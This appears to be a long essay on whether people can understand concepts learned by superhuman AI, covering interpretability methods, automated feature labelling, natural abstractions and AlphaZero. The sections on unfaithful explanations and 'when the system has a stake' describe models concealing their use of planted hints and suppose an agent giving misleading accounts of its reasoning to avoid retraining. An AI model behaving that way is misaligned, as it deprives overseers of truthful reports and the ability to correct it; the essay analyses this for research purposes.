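They also compared their concepts with the medical literature. An AI agent went through 342,647 papers and reproduced 411 published markers in the patients' data. For each disease, the researchers took the ten best concepts and the ten best published markers. Associations from the concepts held up in other patients 64.8% of the time, compared with 41.2% for the published markers. The agent may have reproduced some markers badly, which would make the literature look worse than it is. Still, the result suggests that these models contain useful information missing from medicine's existing markers, and that researchers can extract some of it one concept at a time.

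### What a model gets from human text

The retina, aftershock and orbit networks were trained without text. If the retina network had a feature for the darkness of the ring, nothing in its training connected that feature to the words "dark" or "ring", so the researchers had to make the connection themselves. General language models, by contrast, learn from text in which people have already applied their concepts to nearly everything they care about.

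*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) argues that language matters a great deal. On this view, a vocabulary stores abstractions that earlier people worked out. Hardly anyone could invent number words, for example, but children learn them easily, and adults without them struggle to represent exact quantities. In experiments, people also learn categories faster when the categories have names. Lupyan and colleagues think that a large enough network trained to predict text will absorb the same abstractions, because they help it predict what people write.

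They argue from other people's studies and say that the most direct test would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. Colin and colleagues' comparison of six vision models is a small, partial version of this test. The two models that learned from images and text scored almost the same on localizability as the two that learned from images alone. The models differ in other ways too, but learning from captions did not make the features noticeably easier for people to understand. A model that can use a word correctly may still compute its answers from features that don't correspond to words.

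### Reading words inside a language model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested how much of a language model's internal activity is connected to words. They studied several versions of Claude, the model made by Anthropic, where the research took place. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. Take the internal activity *h* at some layer. A small change to *h* will change the activity in the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones.
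2. Average this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts. The result is a matrix *J*, which describes how activity at that layer generally influences what the model will output.
3. Multiply *J* by *h*, rescale the result, and multiply by *W*, the matrix the model itself uses to turn final activity into a score for every entry in its vocabulary.
4. Read off the highest-scoring entries.

The averaging removes effects that are specific to one text. The result is a list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to output at some point, though not necessarily this time. When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers replaced the activity pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. The model was therefore using the concept,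 and people could read it. In another test, the lens showed a protein's biological function while the model processed its amino acid sequence, without anyone matching features to a database.

The lens can read only a small part of the model's activity. This part never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity and typically contains about 25 entries at a time, but it has a large effect on what the model can report. The researchers split the model's full pattern for a concept into the part connected to words, which had only 6% to 7% of the variation, and the rest, then used each part to replace one concept with another. The word-connected part put the new concept among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, and the rest did so in 5%. When the researchers removed all word-connected activity, the model still wrote fluently and classified text about as well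 as before, but its score on questions that need several steps of reasoning fell to almost zero.

This is the best evidence so far that learning from human text makes a general system easier to understand. A retina network has no comparable word-related activity for people to interpret. If the reasoning behind a superhuman plan or proof also passes through activity connected to words, people can start there when trying to understand it.

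But the method can only return entries from the model's vocabulary, so it couldn't identify a concept with no anchor. Such a concept might show up as a list of words with no obvious connection. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't make sense of some readings, and they don't know whether these are noise from the averaging, concepts without a single-word name, or meaningful content they failed to recognize. Even a familiar concept such as "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in a text, meant to take control of a model) appears as two separate entries, and the reader has to notice that they belong together.

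Most of the features that sparse autoencoders found in the other 90% of the activity were about grammar and bookkeeping, so that part isn't necessarily strange. A more serious problem is that well-practiced skills don't seem to need the word-connected part. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that part. Claude answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

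The value of this result for superhuman concepts depends on what superhuman skill is like. A skill that involves slow, step-by-step reasoning would probably leave readable traces, but one built up through an enormous amount of practice, like speaking fluent Spanish, might leave none. A chess master's sense that a position is good seems closer to fluent Spanish.

### Building names into the model

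Developers can build named concepts into a model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that the company Guide Labs designed this way. The team generated hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents and merged them into a library of over 33,000 concepts. They then labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with these concepts and trained the model to predict the labels as well as the text.

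Near the end of the network, a module splits the activity into three parts: known concepts from the library, an "unknown" part for information that the library doesn't cover, and whatever is left. The model's score for a possible next token is the sum of the scores from these parts, so anyone can see how much each named concept contributed to an output, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

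Madsen and colleagues tested the common assumption among researchers that a model built to be understandable must be weaker. They trained models across a thousandfold range of computing power and found a small loss in performance that did not grow with size. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. All the measures of interpretability improved with more computing power, as the models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them more.

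The team says that larger models become easier to understand under these measures. But training rewarded the models for matching the library, so the result shows that larger models get better at what they were trained to do, not that they would come to resemble the library without that reward. The measures also can't show whether the unknown part gets harder to understand as it gets cleaner. If a much more capable model of this kind had a concept that people lack, the concept would be in the unknown part, and people could learn from the design only how much an output depended on it.

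That would still be useful. A regulator might accept an answer that comes 95% from named concepts and ask for more checks on one that comes 60% from the unknown part. This breakdown would also quantify Schwartz's leftover margin for each answer, which nobody has done for the retina network.

### Whether capable learners end up with the same concepts

If any capable learner ends up with roughly the same concepts, it matters less whether a model learned them from human text. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a version of this idea called the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Suppose *X* is the complete state of a gear, down to the position of every atom, and *Y* is anything some distance away that the gear might affect. Almost none of the detail in *X* makes a difference to *Y*. A good abstraction is a short summary *f*(*X*) that keeps what does:

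P(*Y* | *X*) ≈ P(*Y* | *f*(*X*)).

For most purposes, a gear can be summarized by its angle of rotation. That summary depends on the gear and its surroundings rather than on the observer, so very different learners should arrive at it. On this view, people have a concept of "tree" because it is a useful way to summarize the world, and an AI system that has to predict the same world will have that concept too.

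Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, has described AI thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth suggests that their disagreement on this point explains most of the difference between their forecasts. If the hypothesis fails badly, he writes, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the AI system, and interpretability would offer at best weak rules of thumb that break down in new situations. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10% to 20%.

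Yudkowsky's reply was milder than the view Wentworth attributed to him. He wouldn't be surprised to find recognizable thoughts about electrons in an AI system, because electrons are part of the natural world and thinking about them helps with prediction. He expects less overlap for concepts about what one can do with things, and the least for concepts that depend on the thinker's own nature. His example of the last kind is "easy to understand". How easy something is to understand depends on who is trying to understand it, so a system with no sense of effort might group problems by which methods work on them.

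If Yudkowsky is right, narrow scientific predictors make AI concepts look more understandable than they are overall. These predictors deal with the natural world, where he expects human and AI concepts to overlap most, while a general system also has concepts for plans, people and itself. That would be a reason to lower the forecast of how understandable a general system's concepts will be.

In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo also sorts concepts by kind but reaches almost the opposite conclusion about science. He thinks a system approaching and passing human ability is unlikely to develop alien concepts for everyday objects, such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to recognize a dog than by the features people already use. He thinks alien concepts are very likely in theoretical physics and mathematics, since scientists keep replacing their own concepts with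 more useful ones. He also expects a system to invent many specialized concepts, as people invented "pawn" for chess.

Yudkowsky and Del Rivo may both be right, because they are answering different questions. One is whether the AI system has counterparts to human concepts, and the other is whether people have counterparts to the AI system's concepts. A system could have a good concept of an electron along with a hundred physical concepts that nobody has thought of. Much of the debate about natural abstractions concerns the first question, because people who want to give an AI system instructions need it to understand human concepts. Whether superhuman concepts will be understandable is the second question, which a strong result on the first doesn't settle.

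The hypothesis does bear on the second question in one way. If new machine concepts are good summaries of the world, people might be able to learn them once someone points them out, just as people who have never seen snow recognize it as a distinct thing as soon as they see some. Del Rivo's own examples are consistent with this. He imagines a modern physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500, which would be very hard, but students who start out similarly ignorant now learn electronics in a few years. The argument is weaker for a concept that summarizes thousands of quantities at once, because even a good summary can be too big for a human brain.

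Evidence is mixed on whether neural networks learn the same concepts as people. Networks trained on images can predict some patterns of human brain activity, which suggests that they share some concepts with people. But image networks also tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape, and Ilyas and colleagues found non-robust features that are useful for prediction but not natural to people.

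### Learning without human data

AI systems may become harder to interpret just as they become superhuman. People can often interpret a model trained on human writing because human concepts help to predict what humans write. DeepMind's MuZero mastered board games by playing against itself, so its training gave it no such push toward human concepts. Human text also contains little about how to do things better than any human can, so a system that goes beyond human ability has to learn from something else, such as trial and error.

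Developers train general systems first on text and then, increasingly, by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, such as programs and mathematics problems. This second stage rewards whatever produces the right answer, even if people have no words for it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the word-connected activity already existed after the first stage and was still in use after later training. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show whether such activity would shrink if trial and error made up most of the training. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess without human games, is the clearest example of a system trained by trial and error alone.

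Learning from human text should make general systems' concepts easier to understand than those of narrow predictors. The advantage is probably substantial for concepts that general systems take from people or build out of human concepts, but much smaller for concepts they develop through their own practice. A forecaster who expects superhuman ability to come mainly from practice should therefore raise their estimate of understandability only slightly.

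### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues think that existing words will not be enough, and that people should coin new ones, or neologisms, for machine concepts and for the human concepts they want machines to learn. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment" with a subscript *M* for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept. Marking machine concepts this way might also have helped with the single-cell models, where ordinary pathway names suggested that the models had learned regulation.

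A word is quicker to use than a paragraph of explanation, and it can combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". Words that stay in use also tend to have a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never apply, while a word like "thing" applies to nearly everything and conveys very little.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts could narrow while models are catching up with people and widen once models pass them. Others expect the gap to close by itself as models grow, because models have become steadily better at human tasks. Steerling-8B's results don't contradict Hewitt and colleagues' argument, since they measure how well a model learns human concepts, not how many other concepts it has.

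To show that the idea can work, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers created lists for the new words and used examples of preferred answers to adjust those lists without changing the rest of the model. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. A third, like the one Kim and colleagues describe, stood for what the model itself treats as a good answer. They could learn something about the model's standards by using that word in prompts and reading the answers.

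Length and variety are human concepts that already have names, so the first two words show only that people can teach a model a precise meaning. The third is closer to a machine concept, but the researchers still learned about it by reading answers and describing them in ordinary English, so none of the three words names a concept that people had no existing way to describe. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. Drawing on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that learners can master things slightly beyond their present ability if someone helps them, they think a new word can succeed only if its concept falls within that range. A word for something outside it would be as meaningless to people as Kaiser and colleagues' "barbarbar".

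They also concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing language, although the description could be long and awkward. If so, every machine concept has some connection to existing language, and how well people can understand it depends on the length of the shortest description they could use. If that description is a paragraph, people can learn the concept from a new word and a short lesson. When it is a list of thousands of conditions, a new word makes the concept easier to mention but no easier to understand. The retina network may be somewhere in between. Doctors learned a few of the differences in one lesson, but coining a word for everything the network treats as "male" wouldn't shorten the full list.

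## Who does the explaining, and how hard they try

Ophthalmologists, computer scientists and clinicians who wrote no code have all tried to find out how a network can tell a man's retina from a woman's in photographs. They wanted to know what eye doctors had missed, they could test their ideas on new photographs, and journals published their answers. Few people will ever care that much about one feature of a language model.

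The effort argument is that if the explanations in the record depended on that kind of attention, and a general system has too many features for most features to get it, then the record makes general systems look easier to explain than they will be.

### How thinly the effort would spread

About a dozen papers have worked on predicting sex from the retina since 2017. Nobody seems to have counted the hours behind them, but if each took one person-year, which is probably too low, the total is about 12 person-years. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes a method for labelling features in language models, which researchers have applied to millions of features. Giving each of just one million features as much work as the retina got would take 12 million person-years. Spreading 12 person-years, or about 24,000 working hours, over a million features would give each one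 86 seconds.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the retina network also has many internal features. Researchers studied one question about it, how it recognizes a person's sex, and could also pick one question about a general system.

Incentives widen the gap. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field rewards researchers too little for showing that an explanation is useful. Reviewers accept papers for a new method alone, and the field has no agreed way to tell whether an explanation has succeeded. Retina researchers could measure success by counting how often a doctor identified the patient's sex. Most interpretability methods also need direct access to a model's parameters and internal activity, which companies often keep private for their most capable models. Poplin's group didn't share its network either, but other groups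 could train their own, which few outsiders could afford to do with a leading language model.

Effort doesn't explain the whole record, though. Two researchers replaced the aftershock network with a two-parameter model within about a year, while AlphaFold, despite its fame, hasn't led to a rule for protein folding that biologists can learn. The effort argument also applies mainly to the forecast that people will learn most of a system's concepts. People could still spend years on a single concept that might lead to a new drug, or on the concept behind a decision that a court is examining.

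### Labels written by machines

An obvious reply is that language models can do the work. Automated labelling usually goes like this:

1. Researchers run a model on a large amount of text and collect passages in which a feature is strongly active.
2. They show these passages to a language model and ask it for a short description, which becomes the feature's label.
3. They give the label to a language model that acts as a scorer, and check whether it can use the label to work out where the feature is active in other passages.

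Labelling and scoring features is cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) spent about $50 on 540 features of a small language model, including $45 for scoring. At the same price, a million features would cost about $93,000.

Whether the labels are any good depends on the scoring. In one method, simulation, the scorer uses the label to predict the feature's activity at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. In another, called fuzzing, the scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The score for fuzzing is the balanced accuracy,

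BA = ½(*A* + *R*),

where *A* is the share of passages with the active feature that the scorer accepts, and *R* is the share of passages without it that the scorer rejects. Guessing gives 0.5.

Chen found that the usual fuzzing items can mostly be answered correctly without reading the label. Chen took past tests of 500 random features of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The pipeline had cut the passages with an active feature to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so the peak fell on the middle token in 91.3% of them. A rule that ignores the label and accepts any passage whose middle token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

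The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the pipeline's code. Under a more cautious assumption about where some of the marks fell, the rule scored 0.880 and its lead was no longer statistically significant. But a rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on where they fell, and it scored 0.969.

The scorers may not have used these cues, since they rarely followed the middle-token cue in the few items where it disagreed with the right answer. Still, a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a label when a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher.

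Chen then built a fairer test from ordinary text cut at random points. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, predicted the activity of 49 features with an average correlation of 0.331. With shuffled labels the correlation was 0.013, so the real labels carry information. They may not carry much, because a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activity. The rest could be due to vague labels or a weak scorer, and the test can't separate the two.

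Chen also cites two findings by other researchers that cast doubt on metrics of this kind. The metrics give good scores to sparse autoencoders trained on random networks, which have learned nothing, and they can give a good score to a label that misses what the feature does inside the model.

Finding out what a feature does takes experiments. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to one in neuroscience. When researchers briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. Someone who ran only the first experiment would wrongly conclude that the bird can't sing without the region, because sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream. Language models can compensate in a similar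 way when researchers disable one of their parts. So a researcher has to say what a component is supposed to do, work out what else should change if that is true, and check. A labelling pipeline that only looks at where a feature is active skips these steps.

Hu and colleagues also point out that a sparse autoencoder offers only one of several possible ways to divide up a network's activity. A second autoencoder trained on the same network may not find the same individual features, although its features together can still capture much of the same activity. A million labels could therefore describe features that another autoencoder would have divided differently.

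Some newer methods try to get labels from inside the model. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, call labels inferred from outside behavior superficial. They insert a feature's pattern into a language model's activity and train the model's later layers to describe it in words. In their tests, the trained model could describe features that were not in its training data and, with a small adapter, features from other language models.

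Automated labels are a partial answer to the effort argument. They let researchers search a million features and pick a hundred worth a person's attention, which nobody could do by hand. The slow part of the retina work came afterwards, when Delavari and colleagues turned vague impressions into hypotheses and tested them on new photographs. Nobody has shown that a pipeline can do that step with little effort for an unfamiliar concept.

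### Asking the system to teach

A retina network can't help anyone explain it, but a general system can help through conversation. Kim and colleagues propose "agentic interpretability", in which the model also offers explanations without having to be asked the right question.

Kim and colleagues also propose a way to test the learner. They treat a machine concept as a function that gives a value for any input and output. For example, the value could be whether the model would judge the output a good answer to the input question. After the conversation, the learner guesses the value for new examples. The more often the guesses are correct, the better the learner understands the concept.

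Nobody has given this test to the ophthalmologists who learned to tell male retinas from female ones. The test doesn't require a word for the concept, so researchers could use it even for a concept with no anchor. But they would need a baseline, because if the model approves of 90% of answers, someone who has learned almost nothing can be right 90% of the time by always guessing "good". They would also need a way to look up the true value of *c*. Where that isn't possible, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring results instead, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up.

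A more basic problem is that the model may be unable to explain accurately what it knows. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who produce fluent sentences but often can't explain the grammar. They hope a person's questions would help them and the model work out the rule together. This may be hardest for the well-practiced skills that, in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on Claude, seemed not to need the activity connected to words.

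### Descriptions of new words

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on whether models can describe concepts they learned from examples alone. The researchers used the earlier idea of adding new words to a language model's vocabulary. They trained one new word for each of seven concepts, such as flattery or one-sentence answers, in the small model Gemma-3-4B-IT. They never showed the model a definition, and then asked it what each word meant.

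To check a description, they put it into a prompt in place of the new word and looked at how the model's answers changed. If the model's normal answers score *b* on some measure, the training examples score *t*, and the answers to the new prompt score *s*, the result is

(*s* − *b*)/(*t* − *b*),

the share of the gap that the prompt closes. For one-sentence answers, *b* was 42.9 sentences and *t* was 1.2.

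| Concept | New word | Model's long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions worked almost as well as the words they described, which is encouraging for people who hope models can put their own concepts into English. But the test didn't include human readers. The model described its word for wrong answers as a lack of "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", with truncated sentences and missing words. A reader would expect garbled text from that description, although the training examples were simply incorrect.

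When asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, the model suggested "lack". When the researchers then requested "a lack answer", the model's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different and larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models consistently but look odd or unrelated to people. So one model can pass a concept to another in ordinary English words without any person understanding it, and a test involving only machines would count that as a success.

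The seven concepts were also ones that people already had. The researchers did train a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign higher probability. That concept is less familiar and closer to the case that matters for superhuman concepts.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

If a model had special access to its own workings, asking it would be better than studying it from outside. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports evidence of such access. After some extra training, models described their own internal features more accurately than other models did, including more capable ones. They needed about 0.8% of the training data that a simple comparison method used to reach similar results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that anyone can question a model in a chat window without access to its parameters. That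 would get around one of the barriers that Orgad and colleagues describe.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives a more ordinary reason for the advantage. A model already works with its own internal representations, while another model must first learn to translate them. The advantage therefore follows from how the models are built and doesn't show introspection in the psychological sense. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a related finding that similarity between models largely explained why a model's reports fitted its own judgments about language.

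For someone who only wants accurate explanations, it matters little whether a model's advantage in explaining its own concepts counts as introspection. But if a superhuman system is the best available explainer of its own concepts, its explanations are harder to check, because every outside model that people might use to check them is worse at explaining those concepts.

### Fluent explanations that are wrong

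Models also give explanations that don't match what they did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned this in only a minority of cases. In other experiments, researchers biased a model towards an answer, and the model generally justified its choice with other reasons. In classic psychology experiments, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that were not the causes.

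*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can describe their internal states accurately but not consistently, and that some of their reports are invented. Even a correct report can be uninformative about the model's internal state. For example, a model may call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because its training text contained that fact.

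A system's written reasoning can help people follow its steps, but training that rewards only the final answer doesn't require the reasoning to mention everything that affected that answer. A forecaster who expects people to understand superhuman systems by reading their reasoning is therefore assuming that developers will keep it informative.

Unfaithful explanations probably do the most damage when the concept is new to the learner. A doctor who hears a false explanation about blood vessels can check it by measuring some. If nobody has met the concept before, the learner has less to check the explanation against and may accept a simple false one more easily than a complicated true one.

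### When the system has a stake

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, remarks that nature is honest, meaning that the physical world isn't trying to mislead the scientist who experiments on it. The retina network is honest in the same sense. It can mislead people by accident, for example by relying on a quirk of the camera, but its answer to a photograph is the same whether or not anyone is trying to explain it.

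A general agent's outputs can depend on how it expects people to respond to them. Suppose training has left an agent with a goal its developers would want to remove, and the agent can predict that they would retrain it if they found out. A plan that includes a misleading account of its reasoning would then serve the goal better than a plan with an honest one. Whether a particular system has such a goal is an open question, but a retina network cannot have one.

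A system can also give misleading explanations without a hidden goal. If developers train it on people's ratings of its explanations, they reward whatever people find convincing, which may favor short, confident stories over accurate ones.

Kim and colleagues' method needs a cooperative model. They wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they saw this as a reason to learn from the models soon. For less trustworthy models, they suggest a kind of open surgery, in which researchers question a model while changing its internal activity, as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. A false explanation would have to stay consistent with changes the researchers made themselves.

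Researchers already run simple versions of this check by inserting a pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and asking whether the model detects anything. These experiments can show how often a model's reports are right when the truth is known. They are less informative about superhuman concepts, since the researchers have to know which concept they inserted.

Training incentives can also help people understand a system. Developers could reward a general system when its students do well on new problems, but they can't train a retina network to teach. The ability to talk makes a general system easier to explain if its accounts are reliable, and possibly harder if they aren't. A forecaster who can't tell whether they will be reliable shouldn't shift the forecast much in either direction, but should give less weight to the record of predictors that can't explain themselves.

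### Teaching as the strictest test

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, proposed three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it learned in symbols people can read. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it teaches a person what it learned, and that person then performs better than someone who studied the same data without help. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, says that most modern systems, including AlphaGo, meet only the weak criterion.

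In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues reported the first experimental demonstration of the ultra-strong criterion. They used inductive logic programming, which learns short logical rules from examples. Participants who saw only examples of a certain relation couldn't work out the rule, but those given the rule the system had found could apply it correctly. Muggleton and colleagues concluded that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once stated. The hopeful forecast depends on most superhuman concepts being like that.

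The same paper tested what makes a rule easy to understand. One example defines a relation *p* between two people in terms of another relation, *p1*, which holds between a parent and a child. A reader has to work out that *p* means "grandparent". People's understanding depended on how complex a rule was and on whether it contained unnamed symbols like *p1*.

The difference between the taught group and the self-taught group gives a simple measure of what the explanation added:

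*E* = (average score after studying the machine's explanation) − (average score after studying only examples).

A system can count as ultra-strong only if *E* is positive by more than chance would produce. Delavari and colleagues' lesson doesn't meet this standard, because people wrote it, not the network, and the study had no self-taught group.

*E* can also be negative. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found that people who studied a machine's theory of a simple two-person game did better than self-taught players when the theory fell within certain limits on what people can take in, and significantly worse when it didn't.

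More recently, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, asked whether language models could write the lessons. The subject was how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible, which means choosing tests that rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. A logic program learned the strategy, and language models turned it into plain English. The researchers then divided participants into three groups, and analyzed the results of 144 people:

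- 40 people learned from practice with feedback.
- 62 people also read the explanations that the language models had written.
- 42 people also read short explanations by human experts.

Everyone then chose tests for new circuits, for clogged water pipes and for a number hidden in an ordered list. All three tasks reward the same strategy. The groups did not differ significantly on any of them, though with groups this small the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Among people who had done well on the first problem, the experts' explanations helped with circuits and the language models' explanations didn't. That comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

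Three language models, two of which had also written explanations for the study, rated the machine-written explanations above the short, hand-written templates that had taught people successfully in earlier experiments. The machine-written texts were longer and better organized, and the researchers suspect that they took readers more effort than the problems themselves did. This is a problem for Kim and colleagues' suggestion to test explanations cheaply by using machines in place of students while a method is under development. The language models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may write better lessons. The participants also read a fixed text, so the study doesn't test a tutor that adapts to each learner.

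King wants to revive Michie's criterion and apply it to AI systems that do scientific research. He would test whether a system can teach scientists to make predictions, design experiments or solve problems that they couldn't before. He also wants explanations to faithfully reflect the evidence and reasoning behind a result, because language models can produce persuasive explanations that don't.

That second requirement is necessary because a person can improve without understanding the machine. If doctors learned a useful rule from a system that doesn't use it, the system would meet Michie's criterion but fail Kim and colleagues' test.

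People also have to take the test without the machine, because a doctor using the retina network could identify patients' sex very accurately without learning anything new about retinas. King cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Effort is also a problem in human trials. The 144 participants in the circuit study took about a minute for each of 15 final problems, so those problems alone took roughly 37 hours of their time for one strategy. Repeating that for a million concepts would take about 37 million hours, or more than 18,000 person-years. Faster machines wouldn't reduce this, because people would still need the time to solve the problems.

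## Superhuman game players and AI-written mathematics as closer comparisons

Ophthalmologists couldn't tell men's retinas from women's because they had never needed to and had never tried. That is the only reason the retina network is superhuman at this task.

The same is true of most of the other cases. Radiologists don't train to identify race from X-rays, and scientists already had a theory of planetary orbits that was better than the network. Only the networks for aftershocks and protein shapes were built for problems that experts had worked on for years. The aftershock case ended with a two-parameter model, but the protein case ended with no explanation that biologists can use.

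When people haven't worked on a task, they have missed the easy concepts as well as the hard ones. Experts who have worked hard on a task for a long time have probably found most of the easy ones, so a machine that still outperforms them must calculate faster or use concepts that are hard to find. People will care most about superhuman general systems on tasks that experts have already worked on for a long time, such as proving theorems or designing drugs. Most of the record consists of easier cases, so its successes are weak evidence that people will understand those systems' concepts.

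But a concept that is hard to find may be easy to learn. We can only test this in fields where machines beat people who have practiced all their lives. Board games have provided such cases for years, and mathematics has since the autumn of 2026.

### Olah's conjecture

Chris Olah, a researcher who studies the internals of neural networks, once drew a curve showing how easy models are to interpret as they get stronger. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. The curve has four stages:

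1. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Linear regression, for example, gives one readable number per input.
2. Somewhat stronger models are hard to interpret. They can't express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused substitutes.
3. Still stronger models get easier, because they can express the real concepts. Olah found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet.
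4. Around human level the trend reverses. The concepts stay crisp but become "quite alien".

If the curve is right, evidence from below human level is misleading, because interpretability keeps improving until just before the point that matters. It is also unclear where a retina network belongs on the curve. It beats every doctor at one task, but it is far worse than a person at seeing in general. Its unexplained features may be a weak model's crude substitutes for human concepts, in which case they are weak evidence about alien concepts.

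Hubinger thought that the drop at the end might reflect only the limits of unaided people, and that people with AI help might keep up.

In a later comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah wrote that he had made the curve for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition. He still saw some evidence for its early stages. Networks that read handwritten digits are easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one, while larger image networks get easier again. But he called these observations unsystematic and listed other possible causes, such as less overfitting in the larger networks, less superposition, or some peculiarity of vision.

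Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, objects in the same discussion that the curve doesn't fit language models. Tiny image networks are hard to interpret, but researchers found that tiny language models are fairly easy to interpret, and easier than large ones. The person who started the discussion replied that today's language models may not have reached the third stage yet. Colin and colleagues' comparison of six vision models also counts against the third stage, because it found no sign that more capable models are easier to understand.

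One commenter suggested that as models improve, people could understand a growing number of their abilities but a shrinking share of them. That would be compatible with both the hopeful and the pessimistic reading of the record.

None of this evidence bears on the fourth stage, because none of these networks was better than practiced experts. AlphaZero was.

### How researchers found new concepts in AlphaZero

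AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning in a chess position, and a search procedure that uses those suggestions to explore how the game could continue. Although the program learned by playing against itself, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that probes could read many human chess concepts from the network's activity. Players' existing vocabulary therefore covers a good part of what the program learned.

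Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025; preprint 2023), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that humans don't yet know. They started with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one clearly stronger, chose different moves. For each position, they recorded the line of play that the search rated best and several that it rated clearly worse.

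They then looked for a concept that could explain the preference. They represented a concept as a list of weights *v*, one for each number in a layer's activity. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the activity after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z*⁻ₜ the activity after *t* moves of a rejected line. The method finds the *v* that minimizes

Σ|*v*ᵢ|, subject to *v·z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v·z*⁻ₜ for every move *t*.

In words, *v* picks out something that the preferred line has more of at every step. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimizing the sum leaves most of the weights at zero, which keeps the concept small. (Read literally, a *v* made only of zeros would satisfy the condition, so a working version needs a margin between the two sides.)

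This produced a large number of candidates, and Schut and colleagues applied two filters to them.

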